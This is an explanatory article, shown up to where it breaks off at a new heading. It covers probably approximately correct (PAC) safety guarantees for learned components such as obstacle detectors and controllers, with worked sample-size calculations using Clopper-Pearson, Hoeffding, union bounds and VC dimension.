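# Probably approximately correct (PAC) safety guarantees for learned components in cyber-physical systems

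## What a PAC safety guarantee says

A probably approximately correct (PAC) safety guarantee is a statistical statement that, with high confidence, a machine component fitted to data fails in at most a small, stated fraction of new cases. Control engineers and computer scientists derive such guarantees for cyber-physical systems, which the US National Science Foundation's programme *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)* describes as engineered systems that depend on the close integration of computation with physical processes. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives surgical robots, self-driving cars and the smart electricity grid as examples.

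Learned components, usually neural networks, now handle tasks in these systems that engineers once handled with hand-written rules. Perception components use sensor readings to detect objects or estimate the machine's own position. Prediction components forecast how other things will move, such as where a cyclist will be in two seconds. Control components choose the machine's actions, from planning a manoeuvre to issuing individual steering commands. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys all of these uses and identifies fragility as the main obstacle to using learned components in safety-critical machines.

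An error early in this chain affects the later stages. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified emergency braking system in which a perception system estimates the distance to the car in front, a control system turns the estimate into a throttle signal, and an actuator accelerates or brakes. If the perception system estimates that a stationary car is 80 metres away when it is 30 metres away, the controller can follow its rule perfectly and still not brake. A bad film recommendation does no immediate harm, and a person can review a doubtful loan decision. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a system that acts within milliseconds leaves no time for such a review.

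Engineers sample the environment and accept a statement about probability, though a proof that the component never fails would be ideal. Vin and colleagues regard such a proof as intractable for a whole system with learned parts in every possible environment.

### The statement and an example

Write p for the true probability that the finished component fails on a new trial. The guarantee is

P(p ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

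and its terms have these meanings:

- A **trial** is one independent draw of the thing on which engineers judge success or failure.
- The **failure probability** ε (epsilon) is the claimed upper limit on p.
- The **sample size** N is the number of independent trials on which the claim rests.
- The **confidence** 1 − δ (delta) is the probability, over the random draw of those N trials, that the claim is true.

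This invented example, with invented figures, uses an obstacle detector in an automatic emergency braking system. A trial is one encounter, in which the car closes in on a vehicle, person or object in its path. The encounter ends when the car has stopped or the path is clear. The detector misses the encounter if it reports the obstacle too late for the brakes to prevent contact. The maker wants at most one miss in 1,000 encounters, so ε = 0.001, and accepts a one-in-a-million chance that unlucky data will lead to a false claim, so δ = 10⁻⁶.

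Carmakers have fitted automatic emergency braking to nearly all new US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed delaying a stricter braking standard by two years. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which current systems had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

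### Two layers of probability

The formula has one probability inside another. The inner one, p, is the long-run share of encounters on the road that the detector misses. Once the detector is finished, p is fixed but unknown. Testing the same detector on more encounters lets the maker claim a tighter limit on p, but does not lower p itself.

The outer probability accounts for the chance of drawing unrepresentative data. If a million laboratories each sampled their own N encounters and computed a bound for the detector, any that drew an unusually easy set would see too few misses and could overstate the detector's reliability. With δ = 10⁻⁶, on average at most one of the million bounds would be false.

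Lindemann and colleagues write the same nested statement with different letters, using δ for the failure probability and β for the confidence parameter, which was δ above. Readers comparing papers have to check which notation each one uses, because δ = 0.05 can be a modest confidence setting or an alarming failure rate. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines* (2025), which deals with discrete models of machines, distinguishes in words between a guarantee on the accuracy of what the algorithm learned and the confidence in that guarantee, which depends on the amount of data.

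### From learning a concept to rarely being unsafe

The form of the statement goes back to Valiant (1984). *A Theory of the Learnable* sought a mathematical account of how a program could acquire a concept without being explicitly programmed with it. The learner receives random examples of the concept, drawn from whatever distribution occurs naturally, and must produce, in a feasible number of steps, a program that recognizes the concept. Because a random sample can be unrepresentative and is always incomplete, Valiant allowed a small probability that the learner fails and a small error in the program it produces. A single adjustable number h sets both allowances. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learner outputs a program that misses at most a fraction 1/h of the concept's examples and never accepts anything else. Valiant noted that two separate parameters, now written ε and δ, would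 be more precise.

An example shows why this can work without knowing the proportions. Suppose an urn holds a great many marbles of S types. While the unseen types make up at least 1 per cent of the marbles, each draw has at least a 1 per cent chance of turning up a new type, and that can happen only S times. After enough draws, the unseen types very probably make up less than 1 per cent of the urn. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to bring the unseen share below 1/h with probability above 1 − 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws for a confidence above 99 per cent, whether the types are equally common or one is a hundred times rarer than the rest.

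Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes the model's large influence on machine learning. Control engineers use the same mathematics but bound the probability of a different event. "Approximately correct" originally meant that a program seldom disagrees with the concept it is learning. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, match "probably" to the confidence level and "approximately correct" to the allowed probability of violating a constraint. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, write the event as a function φ(h, z), which equals 1 if the design h meets the requirement under the circumstances z, and 0 otherwise. For a drone, z might be a whole sequence of wind gusts, and the requirement might be that its path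 stays clear of buildings. The guarantee then bounds the probability that φ = 0.

Valiant also required a learner to succeed quickly on every concept in a class. Safety guarantees usually drop this requirement and certify one design. Whether a good design exists or can be found is a separate question. Modern theorems still start with ε and δ as given constants, as *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) does for a result about safety over unlimited time.

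### What the guarantee leaves open

A bound on p applies to the average over all encounters, so the miss probability can be much higher in some conditions. Suppose that 5 per cent of encounters happen in the dark, and that the detector misses one in 50 of those and none by day. Its overall miss probability is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, which meets the target, yet someone who drives only at night faces twenty times that rate. Lindemann and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each individual input requires further assumptions, such as a finite set of possible inputs. A maker who wants a separate bound for night driving needs a sample of night encounters to support it.

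The bound also counts all failures equally, regardless of severity. A late detection at 15 km/h and one at 110 km/h each count as one miss. Because any single car meets a limited number of obstacles, its own miss rate can exceed p. Varshney and Alemzadeh make this point about learned systems in general.

The confidence level 1 − δ describes the testing procedure, not the probability that a particular detector is safe. A given detector's p is either below 0.001 or it isn't. Assigning a probability to either case requires knowing how good detectors tend to be before anyone tests them, information the guarantee doesn't contain. Suppose a laboratory working at δ = 0.05 receives 1,000 detectors, all worse than the permitted ε. On average it will pass at most 50, and every certificate it issues will be false, even though the procedure has worked as specified. Even a correct certificate doesn't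 mean the detector is completely safe, since a detector with p below 0.001 still misses obstacles occasionally.

### Why the trial has to come first

Vin and colleagues base their braking example on an imaginary regulation that requires a car never to come closer than x metres to the car in front in at least y% of cases, with confidence z. In PAC terms, y% is 1 − ε and z is 1 − δ. The guarantee's meaning depends on what counts as a case. Vin and colleagues count a whole simulated run, from the starting scene until the scenario ends, as one case. Counting each camera frame as a case would produce a different claim about the same car, even with the same ε.

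The table below shows this for a hypothetical car that records 30 frames a second, has four encounters an hour and makes half-hour trips.

| What counts as a trial | Trials in 1,000 hours of driving | Average failures that ε = 0.001 allows |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frame | 108 million | 108,000 bad frames |
| Encounter | 4,000 | 4 missed encounters |
| Trip (mission) | 2,000 | 2 trips with at least one miss |
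| Hour | 1,000 | 1 hour with at least one miss |

A failure probability has no definite meaning unless its trial is stated, because there is no fixed conversion between the rows. A three-second encounter contains 90 frames. If bad frames come singly, the car usually detects the obstacle in the next frame and brakes in time. If the 108,000 bad frames come in runs of 90, they can fill 1,200 of the 4,000 encounters, so that the car never detects the obstacle in those encounters, even though the per-frame failure rate is the same. Converting a rate per encounter to a rate per hour also requires knowing how many encounters occur in an hour of driving, which differs between a motorway and a city centre.

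### Independent samples and the union bound

The N trials must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that the outcome of one trial does not influence the next. "Identically distributed" means that all the trials come from the same distribution, and the guarantee is useful only if the encounters the car meets after sale come from that distribution too. Ninety frames of one encounter count as one trial, and fifty encounters recorded on a single foggy morning are less useful than fifty from separate days and places. Samari and colleagues explain that, for data about a moving system, each sample should come from its own independent run. Collecting data this way is slow, expensive and disruptive, so they consider these methods suited mainly to simulators.

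Bounds that hold whatever the distribution is are called distribution-free. This is a large part of their appeal, since no engineer can write down the probability of every traffic situation. The bounds do, however, assume that the distribution in deployment is the same as the one the samples came from. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) compares assumptions like this one to a bridge between the mathematics and the deployed machine. If the assumption fails in deployment, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the car.

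The union bound, which recurs throughout the subject, is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The events need not be independent, because any overlap only makes the true probability smaller. If the detector misses each encounter with probability at most 0.001, it misses at least one of the two encounters on a trip with probability at most 0.002, and at least one of 500 with probability at most 0.5. At 1,000 encounters the sum reaches 1, and the bound is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1.

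The same rule applies to the outer layer. A carmaker also has to worry about cars that brake for no reason, a problem on which NHTSA has asked the public for data. The bound on missed encounters does not cover false braking, which needs its own guarantee and its own trial, such as an hour of driving. If each guarantee has δ = 10⁻⁶, both are true together with confidence at least 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶.

### Training, test and calibration data

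Engineers use data in three ways, and the guarantee depends on keeping track of them. They fit the component to training data. They count the finished component's failures on test data. They use calibration data to set a threshold or safety margin on a component that is already trained. For example, the detector might give each possible obstacle a score between 0 and 1, and the maker would use calibration encounters to choose the score at which the brakes engage.

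Paccagnan and colleagues stress that in the standard test and calibration methods, none of the held-back data may also be used for training. A detector that had memorised its training images would make no errors on them, but that score would not show how well it handles new encounters. The N in many guarantees is therefore much smaller than the dataset, because a team that trains on 80 per cent of its encounters can count only the remaining 20 per cent. Holding back more data tightens the bound but tends to produce a worse detector. Some methods, such as Pick-to-Learn, do allow the training data to count, but they use a different kind of argument, based on how complex the design is or how few of the samples determine it.

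An engineer can also turn held-out data into training data unintentionally, by studying the test failures, retraining the detector to fix them and then running the same test again. The usual test-set bound no longer applies to the second score, even if that score is excellent.

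## Bounds from counting failures on held-out tests

Engineers can get a PAC guarantee without learning theory if they finish the component first, run it on trials that played no part in its design, and count the failures. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls the result the test set bound. It amounts to a confidence interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The calculation depends on the component only through its failure count, so it applies equally to a hand-written rule and a neural network of any size. Langford notes that its one unverifiable assumption is that the trials are i.i.d.

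### When no trial fails

Take the obstacle detector from the braking example, and suppose that its true miss probability p is greater than the permitted ε. It handles any one encounter with probability 1 − p, which is less than 1 − ε. The encounters are independent, so it handles all N of them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. A maker who certifies only after a perfect score will therefore certify a detector this bad with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. The guarantee needs that number to be at most δ, which gives

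N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the right-hand side is 13.8155 / 0.0010005, or 13,808.6, so the maker needs 13,809 encounters without a miss. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), 2,995 are enough. A car that has four encounters an hour would take about 3,450 hours to collect 13,809.

When ε is small, −ln(1 − ε) is almost equal to ε, so N is close to ln(1/δ)/ε. Halving ε roughly doubles N, because a failure that is half as common takes twice as many encounters to turn up. Lowering δ adds far fewer encounters. At ε = 0.001, each further encounter multiplies a barely unacceptable detector's chance of a perfect score by 0.999, so about 2,300 more encounters divide that chance by ten. Cutting δ from one in a million to one in ten million therefore takes about 2,300 more encounters, while cutting ε from 0.001 to 0.0001 takes about 124,000 more.

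Solving the formula for p gives an upper bound of 1 − δ^(1/N) after N trials without a failure, which is close to 3/N at 95% confidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot systems, gives bounds of 13.9% for 20 failure-free robot trials and 5.8% for 50, so a robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could still have a failure rate of one in eight.

Even good detectors can struggle to pass a test that requires a perfect score. A detector with p = 0.0005, half the target rate, would complete 13,809 encounters without a miss in only about 1 of 1,000 attempts. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a p of about 0.0000076, roughly 130 times lower than the certified bound.

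### When some trials fail

If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in N trials is

P(k or fewer) = Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j trials fail. This chance falls as p rises. The upper bound on p is the largest value for which it is still at least δ, since under any larger p so few failures would be too unlikely. Langford calls the calculation binomial tail inversion, and statisticians call the result the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula above.

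For larger k there is no such simple formula, but the bound is a quantile of the Beta distribution, which standard statistics software can compute. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) uses this bound to check estimates of a system's reachable set (the states it can be in at a given time). The check simulates new runs and counts how many end outside the estimated set.

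Suppose the maker of the braking detector wants to allow one miss. The test then needs the smallest N for which

0.999ᴺ + N × 0.001 × 0.999ᴺ⁻¹ ≤ 10⁻⁶

The left-hand side is 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ at N = 16,000, which is too large, and 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ at N = 17,000, which is small enough. The smallest N that works is 16,681, so the miss adds 2,872 encounters to the test. If the maker had instead fixed the test at 13,809 encounters and then seen one miss, the bound would be 0.00121 rather than 0.001.

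| Misses allowed | Encounters needed at 95% confidence | Encounters needed at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 16,681 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 19,121 |
| 3 | 7,752 | 21,342 |
| 10 | about 17,000 | about 34,400 |

Each additional miss allowed adds fewer encounters to the test than the one before. The increase falls gradually towards 1,000 encounters, the average number per miss for a detector exactly at the limit. Good detectors are also more likely to pass the larger tests. At δ = 10⁻⁶, a detector with p = 0.0002 passes the zero-miss test about 6% of the time and the ten-miss test about 90% of the time.

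Many people still use a textbook shortcut that treats the observed failure rate as normally distributed and adds two standard deviations to get an upper bound. Langford shows that this is badly misleading when failures are rare. If no trial fails, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound is also zero, however few trials were run. The Wilson interval is a better approximation, but it can also fall short of its stated confidence when p is close to 0. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) therefore uses Clopper-Pearson intervals for the error rates of a learned perception system, even though they are wider and make the system more cautious. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, also recommend binomial intervals for certifying safety, and argue that several control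 papers were wrong to use a form of conformal prediction instead.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs so many trials

Hoeffding's inequality (1963) gives a bound that anyone can work out on a pocket calculator:

p ≤ k/N + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

The square root is the gap between the observed failure rate and the bound. For a gap of 0.001 at δ = 10⁻⁶, N must be ln(10⁶) / (2 × 0.001²), or about 6.9 million. This is about 500 times the 13,809 failure-free encounters needed to bound the failure rate by 0.001 at the same δ. With 13,809 failure-free encounters, the Hoeffding bound is 0.022.

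Hoeffding's inequality is loose when failures are rare because its gap depends only on N and δ, so it has to be wide enough for the largest possible variance. The number of failures in N trials has variance Np(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001. The gap also shrinks only with the square root of N, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials.

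The Clopper-Pearson bound is never looser than Hoeffding's, and *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) proves this briefly. Let a be the distance from the observed rate k/N up to the Clopper-Pearson bound. A component whose failure probability equals that bound would produce k or fewer failures with probability δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives δ ≤ e^(−2Na²), so a is at most the gap between k/N and Hoeffding's bound. The difference is modest when failures are common. For 38 errors in 100 trials, Langford gets an interval of 0.26 to 0.50 from Hoeffding and 0.30 to 0.47 from Clopper-Pearson.

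Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for averages of quantities that can take any value between known limits, since these cannot be reduced to a count of failures. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) applies it to the share of time steps in which a machine carries out its learned controller's proposal, a number between 0 and 1. When the values vary little, the empirical Bernstein inequality often gives a tighter bound, because it uses the observed spread instead of the worst-case spread. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) uses it for that reason to verify a learned controller.

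### Choosing among models

Suppose a team trains 100 detectors, tests them all on the same 13,809 encounters and ships one that missed nothing. Each unacceptable detector has at most a one-in-a-million chance of missing nothing. By the union bound, the chance that at least one unacceptable detector does so is at most 100 in a million, so the team can claim a δ of 10⁻⁴, not the 10⁻⁶ on its certificate.

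The team can fix this by giving each detector δ/100 = 10⁻⁸, which raises the required number of failure-free encounters to 18,412. That is only a third more, because N depends on the logarithm of δ. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) makes a similar correction every time a machine replans. The planner tests several candidate policies, and a candidate passes only if its corrected binomial bound stays within the permitted failure probability.

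Alternatively, the team can choose a detector using one set of encounters and test only that detector on 13,809 fresh ones. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses both methods. It reserves fresh scenarios for the final decision about how much robots need to communicate, and applies a union bound to the policies that reach that stage.

### Retraining after a failure

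If a team retrains its detector on test encounters that the detector missed, it cannot reuse the same test, because the bound holds only for a detector that the team finished before drawing the test encounters. The team needs to test the new detector on fresh encounters, and it can then use the old test data for training.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) automates this cycle for neural controllers in simulation. The algorithm trains a controller and tests it on randomly drawn scenarios. If any scenarios cause a failure, it adds them to the training set, retrains, and tests the new controller on newly drawn scenarios. It repeats these steps until a test produces no failures or the computing budget runs out.

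Even with fresh data, each attempt gives another unacceptable controller a chance to pass by luck. The published algorithm uses the same δ for every attempt, so after m attempts the chance of a false certificate can be as high as mδ. In practice, the tests in *SMC-ES* are large enough to compensate. With ε and δ both at 1%, a single attempt needs 459 failure-free scenarios, and the experiments used well over 1,000. By the zero-failure formula, 1,000 scenarios keep the total chance of a false certificate below 1% for about 230 attempts.

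A team that cannot predict how many attempts it will need can assign δ/2 to the first attempt, δ/4 to the second and so on, since the sum never exceeds δ. In the braking example, the tenth attempt would then need about 20,700 failure-free encounters.

Collecting fresh encounters is expensive, but a team can sometimes avoid it if an outside laboratory keeps the test set secret and reports only "pass" or "fail". As long as the answer is "fail", the team doesn't learn which encounters went wrong, so it submits the same next detector it would have submitted after any other failure. The whole sequence of detectors is therefore fixed before the test begins, as if the team had listed them in advance. With a limit of 100 submissions, one secret set of 18,412 encounters is enough.

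This no longer holds if the laboratory also reports scores or shows the missed encounters. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) describes the reusable holdout, a 2015 technique that adds noise to some reported scores to keep developers from gradually fitting their models to the test set. The paper also warns that accuracy measured on a small sample is still unreliable with this protection.

### Stopping when the result looks good

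Each row of the table is valid only if the maker chose it before testing. If a maker who planned to test 13,809 encounters sees one miss and continues to 16,681, the number the table gives for one miss, a detector exactly at the limit has two chances to pass. Its total probability of passing is then about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁶, and every further extension increases it. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), on comparing robot controllers that learn from human demonstrations, treats adding trials to a fixed-size test as a form of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result.

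The maker can plan both looks in advance and assign half of δ to each. The detector then passes if it has no misses after 14,502 encounters, or at most one after about 17,400. Stopping early to reject a detector needs no correction, because a rejection cannot produce a false certificate.

Sequential tests extend this idea by letting engineers check the evidence after every trial. They are now common in research on comparing robot controllers, where each trial takes a person's time. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) allows up to 50 hardware trials or 200 simulated ones per controller and stops once the evidence is strong enough, which saves up to 50% of the hardware trials and 70% of the simulated ones. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks many controllers at once. With a plain union bound, each comparison would need more trials as controllers are added, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the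 square of the number of controllers.

### Dividing data between training and testing

A maker with 20,000 recorded encounters who sets aside 13,809 for testing has 6,191 left for training. With the usual split of 80% for training and 20% for testing, the test set has 4,000 encounters, and even if the component has no failures on them, the bound is 0.0034 at δ = 10⁻⁶. To lower the bound to 0.001 with that split, the maker needs 69,045 encounters in total.

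Paccagnan and colleagues plot this trade-off between fewer errors and a tighter bound, using a program that classifies handwritten digits. The best split between training and test data depends on how fast the component improves with more data, which its developer rarely knows in advance. Langford points out that for some learning problems, training on the held-out examples as well would have cut the error from 50%, no better than guessing, to zero.

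Some developers test a model and then retrain it on all the data, including the test set, before release. The retrained detector may well be better, but the bound applies only to the one they tested.

### Results for learned controllers

Most recent tests of this kind take place in simulators, where it is easy to run many independent trials. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, consider a customer who receives a controller from a supplier and can query it but not inspect it. They trained controllers with four reinforcement learning methods (learning by trial and error) on each of three simulated robot tasks, and ran every controller for 10,000 episodes under each test condition. An episode counted as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or exceeded a safety budget. They set the permitted failure probability at 0.05 and used a union bound so that the 90% confidence level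 applied jointly to nine noise settings.

Only two of the 12 controllers passed when tested without added noise. One failed 81 times, giving a Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.0104, and the other failed 287 times, giving a bound of 0.0328. A third failed 460 times. Its observed failure rate of 4.6% was under the limit, but GS and colleagues rejected it because its bound, 0.0510, was over. The result also depends on how failure is defined. One controller completed its task in all 10,000 episodes, which gives a bound of 0.0004 on task failure, but it exceeded the safety budget in 1,952 of them. The certificates hold only for the tested conditions. The controller with 81 failures failed 9,124 times when the team added 5% random noise to its sensor readings.

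In the same experiments, Hoeffding's inequality gave almost no information about one controller. The controller earned an average reward of about 26 points per episode, but the guaranteed minimum for its average was −273. The gap of about 300 points implies that the calculation allowed rewards to vary over a range of about 20,000, far wider than the averages for that task suggest.

*SMC-ES* also tested 25 publicly available controllers for simulated walking and hopping robots, checking only whether they avoided unsafe states such as falling. At ε = δ = 1%, 19 failed. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) applied the same retrain-and-retest cycle to a cart that balances a pole and to a four-rotor drone. Its final controllers passed at 1% with no failures, while the comparison controllers broke a safety limit in 2.6% to 13.7%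 of cart scenarios and 5.3% to 47.6% of drone scenarios. The 1% bound applies to the simulated scenarios. The paper also tested its controllers on a physical cart and drone, in some runs with a large fan blowing at them, and measured tracking error and completion time.

Tests on physical robots are far smaller. The survey *Physical AI* reports a controller that succeeded in 38 of 50 trials. This gives a 95% lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate, so it could be failing more than a third of the time. The survey adds that trials on one robot may be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous period of running, which would make the true bound weaker than the one the formula gives.

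## Bounds from model complexity, including PAC-Bayes

Every encounter that a maker holds back for testing is one fewer for training. Learning theory offers a way to train on all the data and still derive a guarantee. But training searches for a model that does well on those particular encounters, so a low failure count on them may not mean that the model will do well on new ones. A bound based on training data therefore has to hold simultaneously for every model that training could have produced. This requires extra data, and the amount depends on how many such models there are or how varied their behaviour can be.

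### Counting the possible models

A team that tests 100 finished detectors on the same encounters and ships one with a perfect score has to divide δ by 100. A guarantee computed from the training data needs the same correction, but with a much larger divisor, |H|, the number of models in the set H of all models that training could output. The team fixes H before it sees the data.

As with a held-out test, any one model in H whose failure probability is greater than ε has a chance below (1 − ε)ᴺ of a perfect score on N encounters. That is at most e^(−εN). There are at most |H| such models, so by the union bound the chance that any of them has a perfect score is at most |H|e^(−εN). Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

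N ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With this many training encounters, we can be confident at level 1 − δ that every model in H with no training failures has a failure probability of at most ε. This holds however the training algorithm chose its model.

Simple components need little extra data, because N grows only with the logarithm of |H|. Suppose the maker already has a trained detector and uses new encounters only to choose the score threshold at which the brakes engage, stored as an 8-bit number. That allows 256 thresholds, and ln 256 is about 5.5. At ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 19,361 encounters, compared with about 13,800 for a threshold fixed in advance. Each further 8-bit parameter adds about 5,545 encounters, so ten such parameters require about 69,300 in total.

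A neural network with one million 8-bit parameters has 256^1,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is 5,545,177, so for ε = 0.001 the required number of encounters, N, is about 5.5 billion. A car with four encounters an hour would need roughly 158,000 years to collect them. The confidence level makes almost no difference, since ln(1/δ) adds only 13.8 to the 5.5 million. If the maker has one million encounters instead, the formula gives an ε of 5.5, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1.

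If the trained model has some training failures, the team can combine the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality:

p ≤ k/N + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

Here k is the number of training failures. For the million-parameter network, even a billion training encounters leave a gap of 0.053 between the training failure rate and the bound.

### VC dimension

If a parameter can take any real value, H is infinite and counting its models is useless. But many of those models behave identically on a given set of encounters, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the distinct patterns of behaviour instead. A class of models *shatters* a set of points if its models can divide the points into two groups in every possible way. The class's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

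Suppose a detector triggers braking whenever its score exceeds a threshold. For one encounter, some thresholds trigger braking and others don't. For two encounters with scores of 0.3 and 0.6, any threshold that triggers braking at 0.3 also triggers it at 0.6. The VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds.

*Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) proves the corresponding result for k upper limits, such as limits on pressure, temperature and speed. The VC dimension is k. To see why it can't be higher, take any k + 1 points and, for each measurement, pick a point with the highest value. This picks at most k points, so at least one is left over. Any limits that admit the chosen points also admit the rest, so the class can't separate the two groups.

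Blohm also works out a sample size with explicit constants, following a textbook proof. For a VC dimension of d and a model with no training failures, it is enough that

N ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) × (ln(1/δ) + d ln(2N) − ln(1 − e^(−εN/8)))

N appears on both sides, so the smallest value that works has to be found numerically. That value grows roughly in proportion to (d/ε) ln(d/ε). The single braking threshold requires about 74,200 encounters. Counting the possible thresholds instead gives a requirement of only about 36,000, even if the threshold is stored with 32 bits. Because computers store every number with finitely many bits, the simpler counting formula often gives the stronger bound in practice.

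For the usual kinds of deep network, the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. A class with a VC dimension of one million needs about 74 billion encounters at the same ε and δ. Tighter constants would not solve the problem. Large networks can usually reach zero training error even when the training labels are random, in which case they have learned nothing that helps with new examples. A VC bound depends only on the class, the sample size and the number of training errors, all of which are the same for real and random labels. The bound is therefore the same in both cases, and because it must hold for random labels, it is too loose to be useful for real ones.

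Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on the actual training inputs, has the same problem with such networks. Networks trained on real labels still often do well on new data, as a held-out test can show, so neither result means that a particular network is unreliable.

### Learning which steering sequences are safe

Complexity bounds are more useful when engineers describe a system coarsely enough to leave few possibilities. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines* applies this idea to automated lane keeping. A Mealy machine has finitely many states, and its current state and latest input determine its output. Here, the car is in its lane, on the left boundary, on the right boundary or outside the lane. At each time step, the driver steers left, steers right or goes straight. If the car leaves the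 lane, the automated system returns it to the centre, whereas without the system it stays outside.

The method learns which input sequences leave the car in a safe state, without learning the machine itself. It uses Valiant's 1984 algorithm, with safe sequences in the role of the marbles in his urn:

1. The program runs random steering sequences until it has collected L safe ones.
2. It takes each safe sequence that its list doesn't yet cover and checks whether the input at each time step matters, by running the system with every possible input there. If all of them are safe, it replaces that input with "anything".
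3. It adds the generalised sequence to the list.
4. It counts the safe sequences that the list covers and divides by 3ⁿ, the number of possible sequences of n steps.

By Valiant's formula, a confidence of 1 − 1/h for x safe sequences requires L ≥ 2h(x + ln h). With L = 1,000, the results for the car with automated lane keeping were:

| Time steps | Possible sequences | Safe sequences found | Share safe | Confidence | Share safe in 1,000 random runs |
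|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 23 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 81 | 71 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 243 | 207 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 988 | 0.02 | about 0 | 0.87 |

At ten steps, the random runs suggest that about 51,000 sequences are safe, and 1,000 samples can include only a small fraction of them. The confidence of about zero correctly indicates that the 0.02 is worthless. Raising the confidence to 95% would take about two million samples.

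The shorter cases are less impressive than they look. The machine is deterministic, so an engineer could get the exact answer by running all 243 five-step sequences, which takes fewer runs than the method used. At ten steps, counting failures gives a much better bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, 870 safe runs out of 1,000 guarantee a safe share of at least 83% at 95% confidence. Unlike a failure count, though, the learned list identifies the safe sequences. Both shares assume that every steering sequence is equally likely, but drivers don't steer at random.

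### Checking a whole family of specifications

Blohm's thesis measures the complexity of the safety requirement instead of the size of the network. It uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on how signals change over time. An engineer might write the template "whenever the detector reports an obstacle, the car slows to below v within τ seconds" and let software find values of v and τ that fit the recorded runs. The question is whether the resulting specification will also hold on new runs.

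Each choice of v and τ defines a set of runs that violate the specification. The number of runs the engineer needs depends on the VC dimension of this family of sets, not on the number of weights in the car's neural networks. Given enough independent runs, with confidence 1 − δ, every specification in the template that no recorded run violates has a probability of at most ε of being violated on a new run. The engineer can therefore keep adjusting v and τ without collecting more data.

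A theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum implies that if a specification has k adjustable numbers and checking it involves η different polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ, the VC dimension is at most 2k log₂(8eℓη). This bound can be far from tight. For upper limits on two measurements, the theorem gives 21, while Blohm's direct proof gives 2. At ε = δ = 1%, the sample size is about 73,400 runs with a bound of 21 and 6,800 with a bound of 2. A single specification with both limits fixed in advance would need 459 runs.

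Even short requirements can be very complex when they involve time. The template "the signal is positive at time t" has only one adjustable number, t. But if signals can oscillate arbitrarily fast, ten of them can pass through all 1,024 combinations of positive and negative at 1,024 moments, so the template shatters them. The same construction works for any number of signals, which makes the VC dimension infinite. Blohm's thesis therefore assumes that signals have limited variability, and gives a VC bound under that assumption for every template the language can express. Blohm applied the method to detecting anomalies in cyber-physical systems and found the required sample sizes manageable even for complex families of specifications.

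Blohm's method checks only that a violation probability is close to zero, so its sample size grows roughly as 1/ε. Estimating every violation probability to within ε would take a number of runs that grows as 1/ε². However, Blohm's method gives no bound for a specification once a single violation of it is recorded. Small VC dimensions also make such bounds practical for some barrier functions, which engineers use to show that a trajectory stays out of an unsafe region.

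### Giving some models more weight

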